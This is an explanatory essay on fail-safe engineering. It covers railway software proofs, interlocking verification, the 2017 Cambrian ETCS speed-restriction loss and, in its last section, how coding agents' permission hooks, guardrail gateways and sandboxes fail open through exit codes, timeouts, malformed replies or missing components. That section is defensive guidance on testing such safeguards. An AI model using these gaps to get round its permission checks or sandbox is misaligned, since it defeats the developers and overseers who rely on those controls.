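Even after the proof, a fault in the program that translates B into Ada, or in the compiler that turns Ada into machine instructions, could make the final program violate the properties that were proved. The European railway software standard puts code generators in a class of tools that need special attention because they can introduce errors into the final program. Line 14 used certified generators. Pelhate's slides also outline a scheme for a computerised interlocking in which two separate toolchains each produce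 an executable program, and the railway runs both and compares them. A fault in one chain would show up as a disagreement, unless it was a common-mode fault.

Finally, correct code can run on a faulty processor. Lecomte and colleagues say that even software developed in B cannot reach SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level, by itself, because the safety argument must also cover hardware failures. To address this, Line 14 used a coded processor, which attaches a check code to every safety-critical value and updates both in every calculation.

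In a simplified version, the check code of a value x is the remainder when 10x + s + d is divided by 97. Here s is a signature, a constant that belongs to one variable, and d is the number of the current computing cycle. Suppose in cycle 3 the program adds x = 40, with signature 7, to y = 12, with signature 20. Their check codes are 22 and 46. The processor adds the values to get 52. Separately, it adds the codes and subtracts d to get 65. Engineers know in advance from the program text that the sum should have the signature 7 + 20 = 27. A separate checker computes 10 × 52 + 27 + 3 = 550, finds that the remainder is also 65, and accepts the result.

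| Fault | Value | Code carried | Code expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 65 | 65 |
| The adder returns 53 | 53 | 65 | 75 |
| The processor reads x from the previous cycle | 52 | 64 | 65 |
| The processor reads another variable, equal to 40 but with signature 11 | 52 | 69 | 65 |

In the last two rows the value happens to be right, but the code still exposes the fault. The third row is the degradation problem from the refund gate, where a stored copy looks as valid as a fresh one. Real coded processors use a far larger divisor than 97, so a random error is very unlikely to produce a matching code. Because the expected signature comes from the program text, the check can also catch errors introduced by the compiler.

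The checker is separate hardware, designed to fail safe, that permits movement only while correct codes keep arriving. If the processor crashes, the codes stop and the trains brake. Software has no armature, so the design leaves the last step to this hardware. The checker cannot detect a wrong specification, because a processor that adds the wrong distance as specified still produces correct codes.

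### The record since 1998

Leuschel (2024) writes in *Programming in B* that Siemens has adapted the line 14 software for many other métro lines, recently including line 4 in Paris, and that around 100 lines use an Alstom train control system whose code comes from B. In New York, Siemens used the same approach on the Canarsie Line, where trains with and without the new equipment shared the tracks. The Siemens team concluded that development cost less overall than with conventional methods, although the proofs had seemed an extra burden at first.

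Many of these lines share proved components, so they are not a hundred independent trials, but reuse does expose the same code to more track layouts and hours of service. Other published evidence about formal methods in railways is thin. Ferrari and ter Beek (2021), in *Formal Methods in Railways*, surveyed 328 studies and classified 41% as examples, 38% as experience reports and 1.5%, or about five, as full case studies. Ter Beek and colleagues know of no published account of a railway project whose attempt to apply formal methods substantially failed, but they suspect that such failures have occurred and received little publicity. Use of classical B has also declined outside railways, partly because it needs specialists and exhaustive proof is expensive.

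Its main growth has been in checking data. The same train control software runs on many lines, and each installation needs its own figures for gradients, speed limits and distances. In December 2019 a high-speed train from Paris to Rennes crossed points at La Milesse at 165 km/h, though the limit there was 100 km/h. The onboard European train control system was displaying a maximum of 170 km/h. French investigators traced the event to an error in the system's data that verification had missed.

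People used to check such data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues put the work at more than six months for 100,000 items and 1,000 rules, with the data changing throughout. Engineers now write each rule in the mathematical language of B. Once the rules are written, a solver tests every item in minutes. Independent engineers read each rule and confirm that it raises an alarm on every class of error it should catch, so each rule has its own positive controls. When Siemens first tried the solver ProB on data with three planted errors, ProB found all three, plus a real defect that manual review had missed.

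Writing the rules remains slow. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a project in which Anthropic's language model Claude drafts them, a person reviews every draft, and a solver applies the rules to the data. Lecomte and Germain catalogued 147 rules from the European specifications, of which 43 can be checked from trackside data alone, and had formalised 22 of those. The review matters because the solver can establish only whether the data obey the rule as written. If Claude misreads a clause, bad data may satisfy the resulting rule, and the reviewer must catch the error.

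### What testers can cover in a station's rules

The same question is harder to answer for interlocking data, because they contain logic as well as figures. Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail developed with two suppliers in the 1980s, is the main computer-based interlocking on Britain's main lines. Every SSI runs the same core program on special hardware. Engineers write rules for each station, which they call "data" although the rules read like a program. The interlocking runs through these rules in a continuous loop. It collects the state of the tracks, points and signals, computes its response, and sends commands.

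Belgian railways have used SSI since 1992, and Busard, Cappart and colleagues (2015), in *Verification of railway interlocking systems*, give examples from the small station of Namêche. This line governs one set of points, the movable rails that direct a train onto one track or another:

```
*P_01AMN   U_IR(01AM) f
```

One rule in the interlocking data lets points 01AM move to their "normal" position if their locking variable is free. Other rules determine when a signaller may set a route through the station, which points the route locks, and when a passing train releases each part of the route.

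In Belgium, three people check these rules by hand. The rules' author tests that the interlocking responds properly to the signaller's commands. An independent tester then tries each command with every relevant condition at each of its possible values, and the engineer in charge of the project reviews their text. These checks can easily find a missing condition for a green light.

Errors that occur only when two actions overlap are much harder to find. Two routes may each work alone and conflict only if the signaller requests the second while a train is halfway along the first. Namêche has 14 routes, which make 91 pairs, and each pair can overlap at many stages with trains in many places. A station with 190 routes has 17,955 pairs. Busard and colleagues call manual testing of all the combinations impracticable, so the Belgian procedure tests each command separately.

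They used a model checker instead, a program that explores every state a model can reach. They translated the Namêche rules into a model automatically and added two simulated trains. They wrote 139 safety properties by hand, and based both the properties and the trains' movements on the track layout rather than the rules, so that an error in the rules could not also corrupt the checks. The properties require, for example, that two trains never occupy the same place and that points never move under a train.

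The researchers tested the method by planting errors. When they gave points 01AM the wrong locking variable, the model checker found a sequence in which the points moved under a running train. When they removed the locking of one stretch of track, it found a head-on collision. These positive controls are encouraging, but the model is much simpler than a real station. Its signals show only red or green, its trains never stop once started, and it omits level crossings and one of the mechanisms that prevent head-on collisions. Checking 132 of the properties took less than 15 minutes. The other seven took about 100 hours, or 10 with purpose-written algorithms, and the number of states grows rapidly with each added route.

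### How SafeCap turns the rules into logic

SafeCap, a British tool, examines each possible change of state separately, as the proof about the toy request does, without exploring the states themselves. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* that an SSI has around 2²⁰⁰⁰ potentially reachable states.

The work starts with the scheme plan, a drawing of a station's tracks, points and signals. Engineers turn an electronic image of it into a mathematical model. This is the only stage that is not automatic. SafeCap then runs the station's rules symbolically, with letters in place of actual values, and records what each path through them requires and what it changes. This produces a long list of simple state transitions. For each transition and each safety property, a prover has to show that if the property held before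 the transition, it holds afterwards.

The properties are signalling principles from railway standards, 55 of them in 2022. Iliasov and colleagues consider it almost hopeless to prove the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, since drivers sometimes pass red signals and trains must sometimes share a platform. One principle says that whenever the interlocking commands points to a new position, all the track sections over them are clear. In symbols, for every set of points p:

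```
new_command(p) ≠ old_command(p)  ⇒  tracks(p) ∩ occupied = ∅
```

The line from Namêche shows why this can be difficult to prove. It tests a locking variable and does not mention the track. The prover can assume that the lock is free, but it must show that the track is clear. This requires a second property, that the lock stays on while a train is over the points, which must be proved for every rule that releases the lock. British engineers wrote many such indirect rules to save processing power when it was scarce. SafeCap's developers have had to add supporting properties to follow the same reasoning.

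The method scales because the number of obligations is the number of properties multiplied by the number of transitions. The table shows this product for three projects the team had recently completed.

| Project | Routes | Sets of points | Transitions | Obligations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 48 | 11,078 | about 609,000 | 37 seconds |
| Y | 64 | 29 | 4,462 | about 245,000 | 3 seconds |
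| Z | 190 | 64 | 112,560 | about 6.2 million | 265 seconds |

Project Z has only a third more routes than X but ten times as many transitions. The number of transitions depends less on the size of the station than on how deeply the engineers nested the subroutines in its rules. SafeCap leaves fewer than one in 10,000 provable obligations unproved, but in a project like X that could still mean up to about 60 false alarms.

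### Reports, results and status

A failed proof means little to a signalling engineer, so SafeCap traces each violation to its source. Its report shows the relevant lines of the station's rules next to the affected part of the scheme plan. A railway expert still has to sort the violations and choose which examples to present, and a specialist in formal methods sometimes adjusts the proof strategy for a project.

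Some violations are errors that the designers must correct. Others are deliberate, for instance where a train has to couple to the front of another. False alarms arise where the properties fail to capture how the rules work. Iliasov and colleagues also report what they call vulnerabilities, where only some other rule, perhaps for a distant part of the layout, currently prevents the dangerous combination. A later change to that rule could make the combination possible. Like the leftover wire at Clapham Junction, a vulnerability does no harm at first, so a test of current behaviour will not find it.

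By 2022 the team had applied SafeCap to 26 British interlockings from several suppliers. Six were trials, in which the tool consistently found the known errors, planted and accidental, in minutes instead of the weeks needed for manual checking. The trials also exposed vulnerabilities that a designer or checker changing the rules by hand would not readily have noticed. The other 20 were live projects, undertaken to meet a new industry requirement for automated checks. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main lines, introduced the requirement after manual checks and tests missed wrongly specified conditions for moving points, which led to unsafe states on the working railway. According to the *SafeCap* page of SYSTRA, an engineering firm that helped develop the tool, the first deployments checked only a targeted subset of frequently used signalling principles.

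Even so, SafeCap had only an advisory role in 2022, adding a check to the manual process without replacing any of it. To use it instead of manual checking or testing, signalling suppliers would need a safety case for the tool, which the team was then building in stages. The main hazard is that SafeCap misinterprets a rule or fails to report a violation, and a serious error goes unnoticed because everybody trusts the proof. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool formally approved for use on British railways and used in many commercial projects, though approval for use is a lower standard than permission to drop the manual tests.

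Proof is now a routine part of interlocking work in France. In 2009, RATP first ran a proof tool from the Swedish company Prover Technology alongside traditional testing on métro line 3bis, and it later put the tool into regular use on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Ter Beek and colleagues list two later French programmes that use a solver from Systerel. One, dated 2024 to 2026, covers a family of relay-based interlockings at RATP. The other, which began in 2023 and was still running in 2026, covers the national railway's newest interlockings, from Hitachi and Thales.

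SafeCap's proofs cover only the middle stage of the loop, where the interlocking computes its response, and they depend on correct installation on site. Installers must place the equipment as the scheme plan shows, connect each input and output to the function the rules assign to it, and wire points together wherever the plan shows them moving together. If an SSI had controlled signal WF138 at Clapham Junction, and a leftover wire had fed its input for track circuit DL, the interlocking would have treated an occupied track as clear, even though every proof about its rules would still have been correct.

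## The Cambrian line in 2017: a restart that lost the speed limits

A proof about an interlocking's rules applies to the running system only if those rules are loaded. On the night of 19 October 2017, a signalling computer in Wales restarted as a safety measure and came back without seven speed restrictions, and trains ran without them the next morning. The computer's designers had built it to SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level.

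### What a SIL 4 claim contains

The designers of the Welsh system worked to the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the European standard for the evidence behind safety-related electronic signalling. NEN's *Railway applications* (2018), the Dutch publication of the next edition, sets out the method in detail. BSI's *Railway Application* (2026), the British publication of the newest edition, keeps the same structure but updates the requirements on tests, software tools and cybersecurity.

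The analysis begins with a hazard, such as a train running at an unsafe speed. The railway and its supplier agree on a tolerable hazard rate, which is how often the hazard may occur per hour. They then divide this rate among the functions that prevent the hazard, and each function's share determines its SIL.

| Level | Tolerable failures per hour | Equivalent to one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |
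| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |

Engineers can calculate these rates for random failures, such as a broken chip, but not for design mistakes. Each level therefore also requires development, checking and management methods meant to prevent such mistakes. A function that meets the failure rate without using these methods does not reach the level. No practical test could run long enough to observe a SIL 4 rate, so a claim to meet it depends heavily on analysis and on how people did the work.

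At SIL 3 and SIL 4, no single random hardware fault may be dangerous, and the standard allows three ways to ensure this. Inherent fail-safety uses one item whose credible faults are all harmless, such as a type N relay, which has an armature that falls under its own weight. Composite fail-safety uses at least two independent items, which must agree before the system does anything permissive. Reactive fail-safety uses one item to do the work and an independent check that detects any dangerous fault and quickly forces a safe state, as with the coded processor on line 14.

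Adding a second item helps only if somebody or something detects the first fault in time. Suppose two identical items each fail at a rate r, and T is the time it takes to detect a fault and force a safe state. The rate of dangerous double failures is then roughly:

```
rate ≈ 2 × r² × T
```

If each item fails once in 10,000 hours and T is one hour, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. If only maintenance staff can find the fault, and they find it after about 1,000 hours, the approximation becomes poor and the pair is only about ten times better than a single item. If nobody has planned a way to detect the fault, the standard sets the detection time to the system's lifetime. Like the calculation for two relay contacts, the formula leaves out common-mode faults.

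The standard also requires that, once a fault has forced a system into a safe state, later faults do not cancel that state. Staff may lift it only in a controlled manner, as part of a corrective procedure.

The supplier collects all this evidence in a safety case, which has six parts: a definition of the exact system and version, a quality management report, a safety management report, a technical explanation of why the design is safe, references to the safety cases of any equipment the system depends on, and a conclusion. A reusable product, a type of application and a particular installation can each have a safety case. On the Welsh project, an independent safety assessor reviewed the documents before a panel at Network Rail decided whether to accept them.

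### From the restart to the driver's report

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Train Control System (ETCS), which replaces lineside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. The radio block centre, a computer at Machynlleth, sends each train its movement authority (permission to travel along a specified stretch) and the maximum speed, which equipment on the train supervises automatically.

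Signallers enter temporary speed restrictions at a terminal. A server called GEST stores them and passes them to the radio block centre. Seven restrictions were in force in October 2017, all on the coast line, to give people at level crossings enough time to see an approaching train.

According to RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), the trouble began just after 23:00, when equipment on a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already released and the system had since given to another train. This conflict made the radio block centre's software restart, which the engineers call a rollover. These restarts happened 10 to 12 times a year. During this one, the three trains on the line received no movement authorities, which was the safe response.

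The restart erased the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory, and GEST should have reloaded them automatically. The signallers had to confirm that it had by comparing the restrictions on their terminal with a printed list. The two matched, so at about 23:19 they unlocked the radio block centre and the three trains continued.

Passenger service resumed at 07:17 the next morning. The drivers of the first three trains over the affected line reported no problems. At about 10:02 a fourth train, on its way to Pwllheli, ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction between Barmouth and Llanaber. At that speed, anyone at the crossing would have had three-eighths of the intended warning time. Nobody was hurt. The driver reported that his screen was wrong, and a technician then discovered that the system was sending no restrictions to any train.

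RAIB's interim report *Loss of speed restrictions on the Cambrian line* (2018) adds that losing many of the restrictions made little difference to train speeds, because trains were already slowing for stations or permanent limits. The system would also have omitted an emergency restriction for damaged track if one had been in force.

Drivers have to read a weekly notice of restrictions and report any that their screen does not show. The first three drivers did not report the missing restrictions. RAIB calls this undesirable but does not count it as a cause, because ETCS is supposed to enforce the restrictions without relying on drivers' memory. At Clapham Junction, too, several drivers passed a fault before anyone reported it.

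### The thread that stopped

The GEST server's program consists of several threads, which are parts of a program that run side by side. Three of them carried data between the signallers and the radio block centre:

```
signallers' terminal
        ↕
Supervision thread
        ↕
Operation thread
        ↕
RBC Comm DATA thread
        ↕
radio block centre
```

The two outer threads handled communications. Each exchanged messages with the equipment at its end every half second and raised an alarm if that link failed. Between them, the Operation thread supplied the restrictions to the radio block centre after a restart. It also compared the list held there with the signallers' entries and sent display instructions to the terminal, but only when something had changed.

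Nothing monitored the Operation thread. If it stopped, both outer threads kept running and both links stayed healthy. The radio block centre received no restrictions after a restart, and its software treated this as there being none. The terminal received no changes, so it kept showing the list from before the restart.

| After a restart | Operation thread running | Operation thread stopped |
|---|---|---|
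| Restrictions in the radio block centre | reloaded | none |
| Flags marking them on the terminal | turn red, vanish, then return one by one in green | reappear all at once in green |
| Button to unlock the radio block centre | active if the data match | active |
| Alarms on the two links | silent | silent |

The flags' unusual behaviour was visible during the reload, but the signallers' instructions required them only to check the result afterwards, when every flag was green. A software check should have kept the unlock button inactive if the restrictions did not match, but this check failed too.

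A corrupted label in a database probably caused the stoppage. GEST stored each restriction in two forms, in kilometres for the signallers and as distances from beacons in the track for the radio block centre. The same identity label linked the two. If a restriction was called TSR01 in one form and TSR07 in the other, the Operation thread could not find a matching pair when it read the database. The programmers had not provided for this case, so the thread stopped with an "unknown exception" message.

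GEST had two servers, so one could take over if the other failed. A server read its stored copy of the restrictions when it took over, so a corrupted label could go unnoticed until then. Even after the Operation thread stopped, trains received the correct restrictions because the radio block centre still had them in memory. The restrictions disappeared only at the next rollover, and nothing limited how long the system could run in this condition. The error message appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked. A signaller who tried to change a restriction would have received an error, but nobody needed to change one.

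The previous rollover, on 27 September, had reloaded everything correctly. At 10 restarts a year, the radio block centre would have had more than 60 since the line's full commissioning in March 2011. Even a long run of successful restarts provides little evidence of what will happen when a restart coincides with another fault.

The evidence for this explanation is strong but incomplete. Ansaldo STS, the Italian supplier now part of Hitachi, built a replica of the system in France. Few design records survived, so its engineers had to work out from the software how GEST operated. They reproduced the failure by stopping the Operation thread and leaving the others running. Every other fault they tried would have produced an alert or a log entry that was absent on the night. They also found that a corrupted label could stop the thread. On 20 October, the technician had seen the "unknown exception"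 message while restarting one server, and clearing the database had fixed the other.

However, staff had deleted the databases and overwritten the server's event log while restoring the service, so RAIB could not confirm the corruption or determine its origin. A maintenance error, a software error or a failing disk could have caused any corruption. RAIB considers the design lessons valid even in the unlikely event that something else stopped the thread.

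### Two checks with one point of failure

The ETCS specifications require SIL 4 for the speed information sent to trains and make no exception for temporary restrictions. Ansaldo STS had designed GEST only to SIL 2. To make up the difference, its designers relied on the signallers to check each reload. This resembles what EN 50129 calls composite fail-safety, with the software and a person as the two items that must agree.

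A simple calculation shows what the check was supposed to add. Suppose GEST failed to load a restriction at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the lowest rate in the SIL 2 range, and the signallers overlooked one such failure in 100. Restrictions would then be lost at 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within SIL 4. But if the fault that prevents the reload also leaves the old list on the screen, the signallers will miss the failure every time, however careful they are, and the rate will stay at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

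The signallers were independent of the software but depended on it for their information, because the Operation thread both loaded the restrictions and supplied the evidence that it had loaded them. EN 50129 now states explicitly that where a safety argument relies on two independent functions, neither may depend on the other's output for its safety. Either separate data paths for the upload and the display or an alarm on the Operation thread would have prevented the failure.

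Keeping the restrictions in memory that survives a restart would have prevented it too. The radio block centre already stored permanent speed limits this way. Railway standards normally allow a temporary restriction to last six months, but some of these dated from 2014, because Network Rail planned to close or upgrade the crossings rather than make the restrictions permanent. If it had made them permanent, the restart would not have erased them.

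### How the assurance missed it

The designers knew that the safety argument depended on the signallers' screen. Their hazard log, a running record of dangers and the measures against them, included the risk that GEST would load or display the wrong restrictions. It also included the condition that the displayed data must always match the data in the radio block centre. The weakness remained because nobody turned this condition into a precise requirement, and the later checks did not make up for that.

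Ansaldo STS engineers in France wrote the software requirements, and colleagues in Spain designed the program. The documents required the terminal to show the current state of the restrictions constantly, but did not mention that this information had to travel by a separate path. The software requirements also omitted a relevant system requirement that the terminal be updated from the radio block centre's regular messages. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably did not know that the two paths had to be separate.

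Test 27 was supposed to confirm that the screen matched the radio block centre, but it included nothing to establish whether they would still match when part of the software failed. A theoretical analysis of possible failures normally supplements such tests, but Ansaldo STS could not produce a record of one that covered a stopped thread.

GEST also had no product safety case of its own. Its justification relied on a version for LGVEE, the high-speed line from Paris towards Strasbourg, and analysed only the differences between the two. The Cambrian safety report stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that its design was unfinished.

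The designers then moved the restrictions into permanent memory for the French line. Track maintenance staff there entered the restrictions at a terminal away from the signallers, who would otherwise have had to ask them to verify the list after every restart. The change also happened to remove the weakness, but the Cambrian line kept the old design. Ansaldo STS could have converted the line later but thought this unnecessary because the signallers checked the screen.

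The independent assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, came close to finding the gap. It commented that it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and put the comment in its most serious category. Ansaldo STS replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not required a product safety case, and supplied SNCF's comments on a document about the whole LGVEE system. Five of these concerned GEST, and all had been resolved. The assessor accepted this as evidence of an independent assessment and closed its comment before the French system entered service. If the comment had stayed open, Network Rail's panel might have asked for more evidence.

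Network Rail countersigned the GEST safety report. As the client, it should have helped to develop the requirements and recognised what they lacked, but RAIB thinks it probably did not have the necessary experience. It had hired specialists and set up review groups, but neither they nor the assessor had been instructed to review GEST's requirements critically. Another body certified that the line complied with European rules for compatible equipment, but those rules did not cover GEST. None of these organisations had traced the path from the radio block centre's memory to the signallers' screen.

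Someone assessing an agent gate can make the same mistake with a vendor's audit report. The report may cover a different version, an earlier design or a larger product in which the gate is a minor component. It supports a fail-closed claim only if the auditor examined this gate, with the policy store and restart procedure the customer uses.

### The recommendations and the repair

RAIB made five recommendations, all of which are now complete or closed. Oliver Stewart of the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, reported on them in letters (Stewart 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024).

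| Recommendation | Addressed to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define the client's duties when buying safety-critical software | Network Rail | Closed March 2023, after the industry issued a new standard |
| Review the design and safety process, including the need for separate data paths | Hitachi | Implemented December 2020 |
| Collect and share lessons from software failures | Network Rail | Closed March 2024, with a library of case studies |
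| Save data before restoring service | Network Rail and Hitachi | Implemented May 2021, with a written procedure |
| Ensure to SIL 4 that restrictions are correct after a restart | Hitachi | Closed March 2024; repair in use since May 2022 |

The published evidence for these outcomes varies in strength. As evidence of its design process, Hitachi mostly listed certificates, standards and later projects. The regulator also asked how Hitachi used analyses of degraded operation to prevent future errors. Stewart's 2020 letter records the answer as "See previous response". That earlier response had referred in general terms to Hitachi's management procedures. The regulator accepted the review as complete. RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023) recorded no concerns about any of the responses, although two recommendations were still open.

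The technical repair is more convincing because it changes the design. The radio block centre now keeps temporary restrictions in memory that survives a restart, so it no longer depends on a reload. According to Stewart's 2024 letter, tests showed that the 2017 failure could not recur. But Network Rail's integration tests "did not form a significant part" of its claim for the system's integrity, because testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. The claim relies instead on the system's compliance with the European standards, and an independent body assessed that compliance. The original system had also been assessed under those standards, so the value of the new claim depends on how closely the assessors examined what happens to the restrictions in a restart.

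Before the repair, Network Rail relied on procedures. At first, staff re-entered every restriction by hand after a rollover and ran a test train to confirm that its screen showed them. Later they triggered a second restart and checked the reload in a separate data logger. They also confirmed every day that the system was sending the restrictions to trains. The daily check alone might not have helped in 2017, because the driver's report came only 11 hours after the restart.

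Hitachi also changed the software in March 2019 to remove the kind of conflict that had triggered the restart. A year later, Network Rail reported no rollovers since the change, and told the regulator that a rollover "is not a fault" but a safe response. The restart itself was safe, since no train received permission to move during it, but the danger arose when the system left that state. Having fewer restarts reduces the chances of losing the speed restrictions without making each restart safer.

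### Bringing a gate back into service

The Cambrian failure could not happen in the same way on HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, according to its operator's explanation in Stewart's 2024 letter. The interlockings that enforce HS1's speed restrictions also store them. When the signallers' control system restarts, it gets its information from the interlockings, so the screen initially shows the restrictions they are enforcing. Staff can also set certain restrictions with a padlocked switch beside the equipment, and the switch keeps its position through a power cut.

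An agent gate may have no such switch, but its enforcement point can still distinguish an empty list of restrictions from a list that has not arrived. The radio block centre's software treated the two alike, as did the ten-line refund gate when it restarted without its policy file. A policy engine that restarts without its policy can fail in the same way. After a restart, the enforcement point should refuse every call until it has received a complete policy of the expected version. In the Cambrian case, a message that seven restrictions were expected would have exposed the loss, if it had not also passed through the Operation thread.

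A dashboard's "policy loaded" message doesn't prove that the gate is enforcing the policy, because the message may come from the policy store, a cached copy or the same process that failed to load the rules. The equivalent of the test train is to send a $380 refund request through the restarted gate, with a test account in place of the real payment provider, and confirm in that account's ledger that no money moved. A permitted $38 refund sent the same way should then appear in the ledger, because an empty ledger could also mean that the test never reached the gate.

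## Coding agents: what happens when the permission check itself breaks

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents let the developer add a permission check, and their makers state what happens if that check breaks. Usually the command still runs, much as the Cambrian line's radio block centre treated a missing list as an empty one. Most of these agents have a setting that blocks the command instead.

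### From a proposed command to a running one

Suppose an agent working on the shop's website proposes a command that deletes the folder `backups` to free disk space. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the command goes through up to four checks before it runs.

The first check is a pre-tool hook, a program that the harness (the software around the model) runs before each tool call. The hook receives the proposed command as JSON and can refuse it. If the hook doesn't refuse the call, the harness applies fixed rules that allow or deny calls by pattern, such as every command that starts with `git`. If no rule decides the call, the harness asks the developer or, in what Anthropic calls auto mode, sends the call to a language model that assesses its risk. An operating-system sandbox can also limit the files and network addresses that a running command can reach, regardless of who or what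 approved it.

According to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*, a hook that returns "allow" in Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems, overrides the product's access policies, including any that deny the call. A mistaken hook can therefore allow a call that would have been blocked without it. Docker's *Hooks* says that Docker Agent runs an ordinary pre-tool hook only when it would otherwise ask for approval, so a check that must run on every call belongs in a separate "tool guard". Changing a hook's fail-mode setting doesn't help with calls that never reach the hook.

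### Exit codes and fail modes

When a program ends, it leaves a number, called an exit code, for the software that started it. Zero means success, and by Unix convention 1 means failure. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the code editor Cursor normally interpret the exit code of a pre-tool hook like this:

```
0                no objection, unless the output contains a refusal
2                refuse the call
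anything else    the hook is broken; do not block the call
```

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* warns that a hook that follows the Unix convention and signals refusal only with exit code 1 never blocks anything. A mistyped script path also prevents the hook from blocking anything, because the shell exits with a code such as 127 when it cannot find the script.

The table shows what each product does by default when a pre-tool hook fails. "Runs" means the failed hook does not stop the call, although a later rule or prompt still might.

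| Product | Hook crashes | Hook times out | Reply is malformed | Server is unreachable | How to make it refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | runs | runs | runs | runs | `onFailure: "block"` on the hook |
| Cursor | runs | runs | runs | depends on the script | `failClosed: true` on the hook |
| Codex | runs | runs | runs | depends on the script | the script must exit with 2 |
| Azure SRE Agent | runs | runs | runs, for a hook that asks a model | depends on the script | `failMode: block` on the hook, for crashes and timeouts |
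| Cisco DefenseClaw | depends on the host agent | depends on the host agent | runs | runs | two settings, described below |
| Docker Agent | refuses | refuses | refuses | depends on the script | already the default |

The Cursor row follows Cursor's *Hooks*. The Codex row relies on Vaughan's independent guide, *Codex CLI Hooks* (2026). OpenAI's *Hooks* describes the same treatment for a reply with unsupported fields. Codex marks the hook as failed, reports the error and continues the call.

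DefenseClaw is an add-on for other agents that installs hook scripts to send each call to a checking service, which Cisco calls the gateway. Cisco's *Fail modes* distinguishes transport failures, in which the gateway is down or returns a server error, from response failures, in which it rejects the request, returns malformed JSON or gives no verdict. By default, the call runs with a warning in both cases. Setting `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY=1` blocks calls only on transport failures, while setting `guardrail.hook_fail_mode` to `closed` blocks them only on response failures. For a strict production system with a single customer, Cisco recommends only the `closed` setting, so calls still run while the gateway is down.

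DefenseClaw's configuration can also mislead an auditor. An older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, defaults to `closed`, but the hook scripts ignore it. If a script cannot start, the two working settings have no effect either, because the script reads them. The outcome then depends on the agent that tried to run the script.

Claude Code has an exception on Windows, where some failed hooks block the call even without `onFailure` set if Git Bash, a Unix-style shell, is missing. Installing Git for Windows, which includes that shell, can make the same hook fail open. As in the Clapham Junction rail crash, unrelated work can remove a protection, so the developer should set `onFailure` explicitly and retest the hook after such changes.

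By default, Claude Code waits 600 seconds for most pre-tool hooks to finish, then lets the call continue if they haven't. A tester who watches a stalled hook for only five minutes may record the call as blocked when it is still waiting. The test has to run longer than the timeout, or the tester has to shorten the timeout first.

### Failures the harness does not notice

A fail-mode setting takes effect only if the harness detects a failure. Suppose a Claude Code hook prints a valid JSON refusal and exits with code 0, but the developer's shell prints a greeting first. Claude Code then treats the whole output as plain text and ignores the refusal. Setting `onFailure: "block"` does not help, because Claude Code counts plain text with exit code 0 as success. Exit code 2 blocks the call regardless of what the hook prints.

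An error handler inside the hook can also hide a failure. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Hooks not firing. Cannot have guardrails*, a developer on Windows described a hook that correctly blocked calls when run by hand but allowed the same calls in Cursor. Cursor had put an invisible character in front of the JSON it sent to the hook. The script could not parse the input, and its error handler returned "allow", so Cursor received a well-formed approval. The manual test missed the fault because its input lacked the extra character.

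The same reply can also have different effects across products, or across hook types within one product. When a Claude Code hook returns "ask", the developer gets a prompt. Cursor accepts "ask" from a general pre-tool hook but does not enforce it. Codex, as of May 2026, counted it as a failed hook and continued the call. In Azure SRE Agent, `{"decision": "block"}` refuses a call if it comes from a script, but if it comes from a hook that asks a language model for its verdict, the software treats it as malformed and allows the action. A hook that prompts the developer or blocks a call in one setting can therefore let the call through when moved to another.

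Sometimes the agent runs without the hook. Codex skips a new or changed hook until the developer has reviewed it, unless an administrator manages the hook centrally. Codex prints a warning at start-up, but after an update to a policy hook, the agent can run without that hook until somebody reviews it. Docker Agent can load extra hooks from separate files, and it skips a malformed file with a logged warning. Docker's guards refuse on every failure once loaded, but a guard defined only in a malformed file would never load.

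Defaults can also change between versions. In the forum thread *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user reported a bug in which Cursor 3.4.17 blocked an action when a hook returned `null`, which earlier versions had accepted as permission. Claude Code added support for `onFailure` in version 2.1.295. A test result therefore applies only to the version, operating system and configuration tested.

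Anthropic gives a simple test for its `onFailure: "block"` setting. The developer registers a hook with that setting and a missing script, then asks Claude to run `ls`, a harmless command that lists files. Claude Code should block the call and name the setting in the error. Without the setting, `ls` runs, so repeating the test that way serves as a positive control, confirming that the test can detect a gate that fails open.

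The same method works for a script that crashes, hangs or prints nonsense, and for a web server that is switched off. A command that creates an empty marker file is better than `ls` for these tests, because the tester can check for the file instead of relying on the agent's report of what happened.

### When the sandbox cannot start

On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs helper programs such as `bubblewrap`. Anthropic states that if one is missing, or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. Setting `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` to `true` makes it exit at startup instead. Anthropic intends this setting for organisations that require the sandbox as a security gate.

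The default matters most when a developer has turned off permission prompts. Anthropic advises running such sessions only inside a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime, because isolation then protects the system in place of the prompts. A start-up warning may go unread if the agent runs unattended overnight.

The hook settings in the table do not control sandboxes, so each product's sandbox needs a separate test. The tester starts the agent on a spare machine that lacks a component the sandbox needs, then asks the agent to create a marker file outside the permitted folder. The test fails if the file appears.

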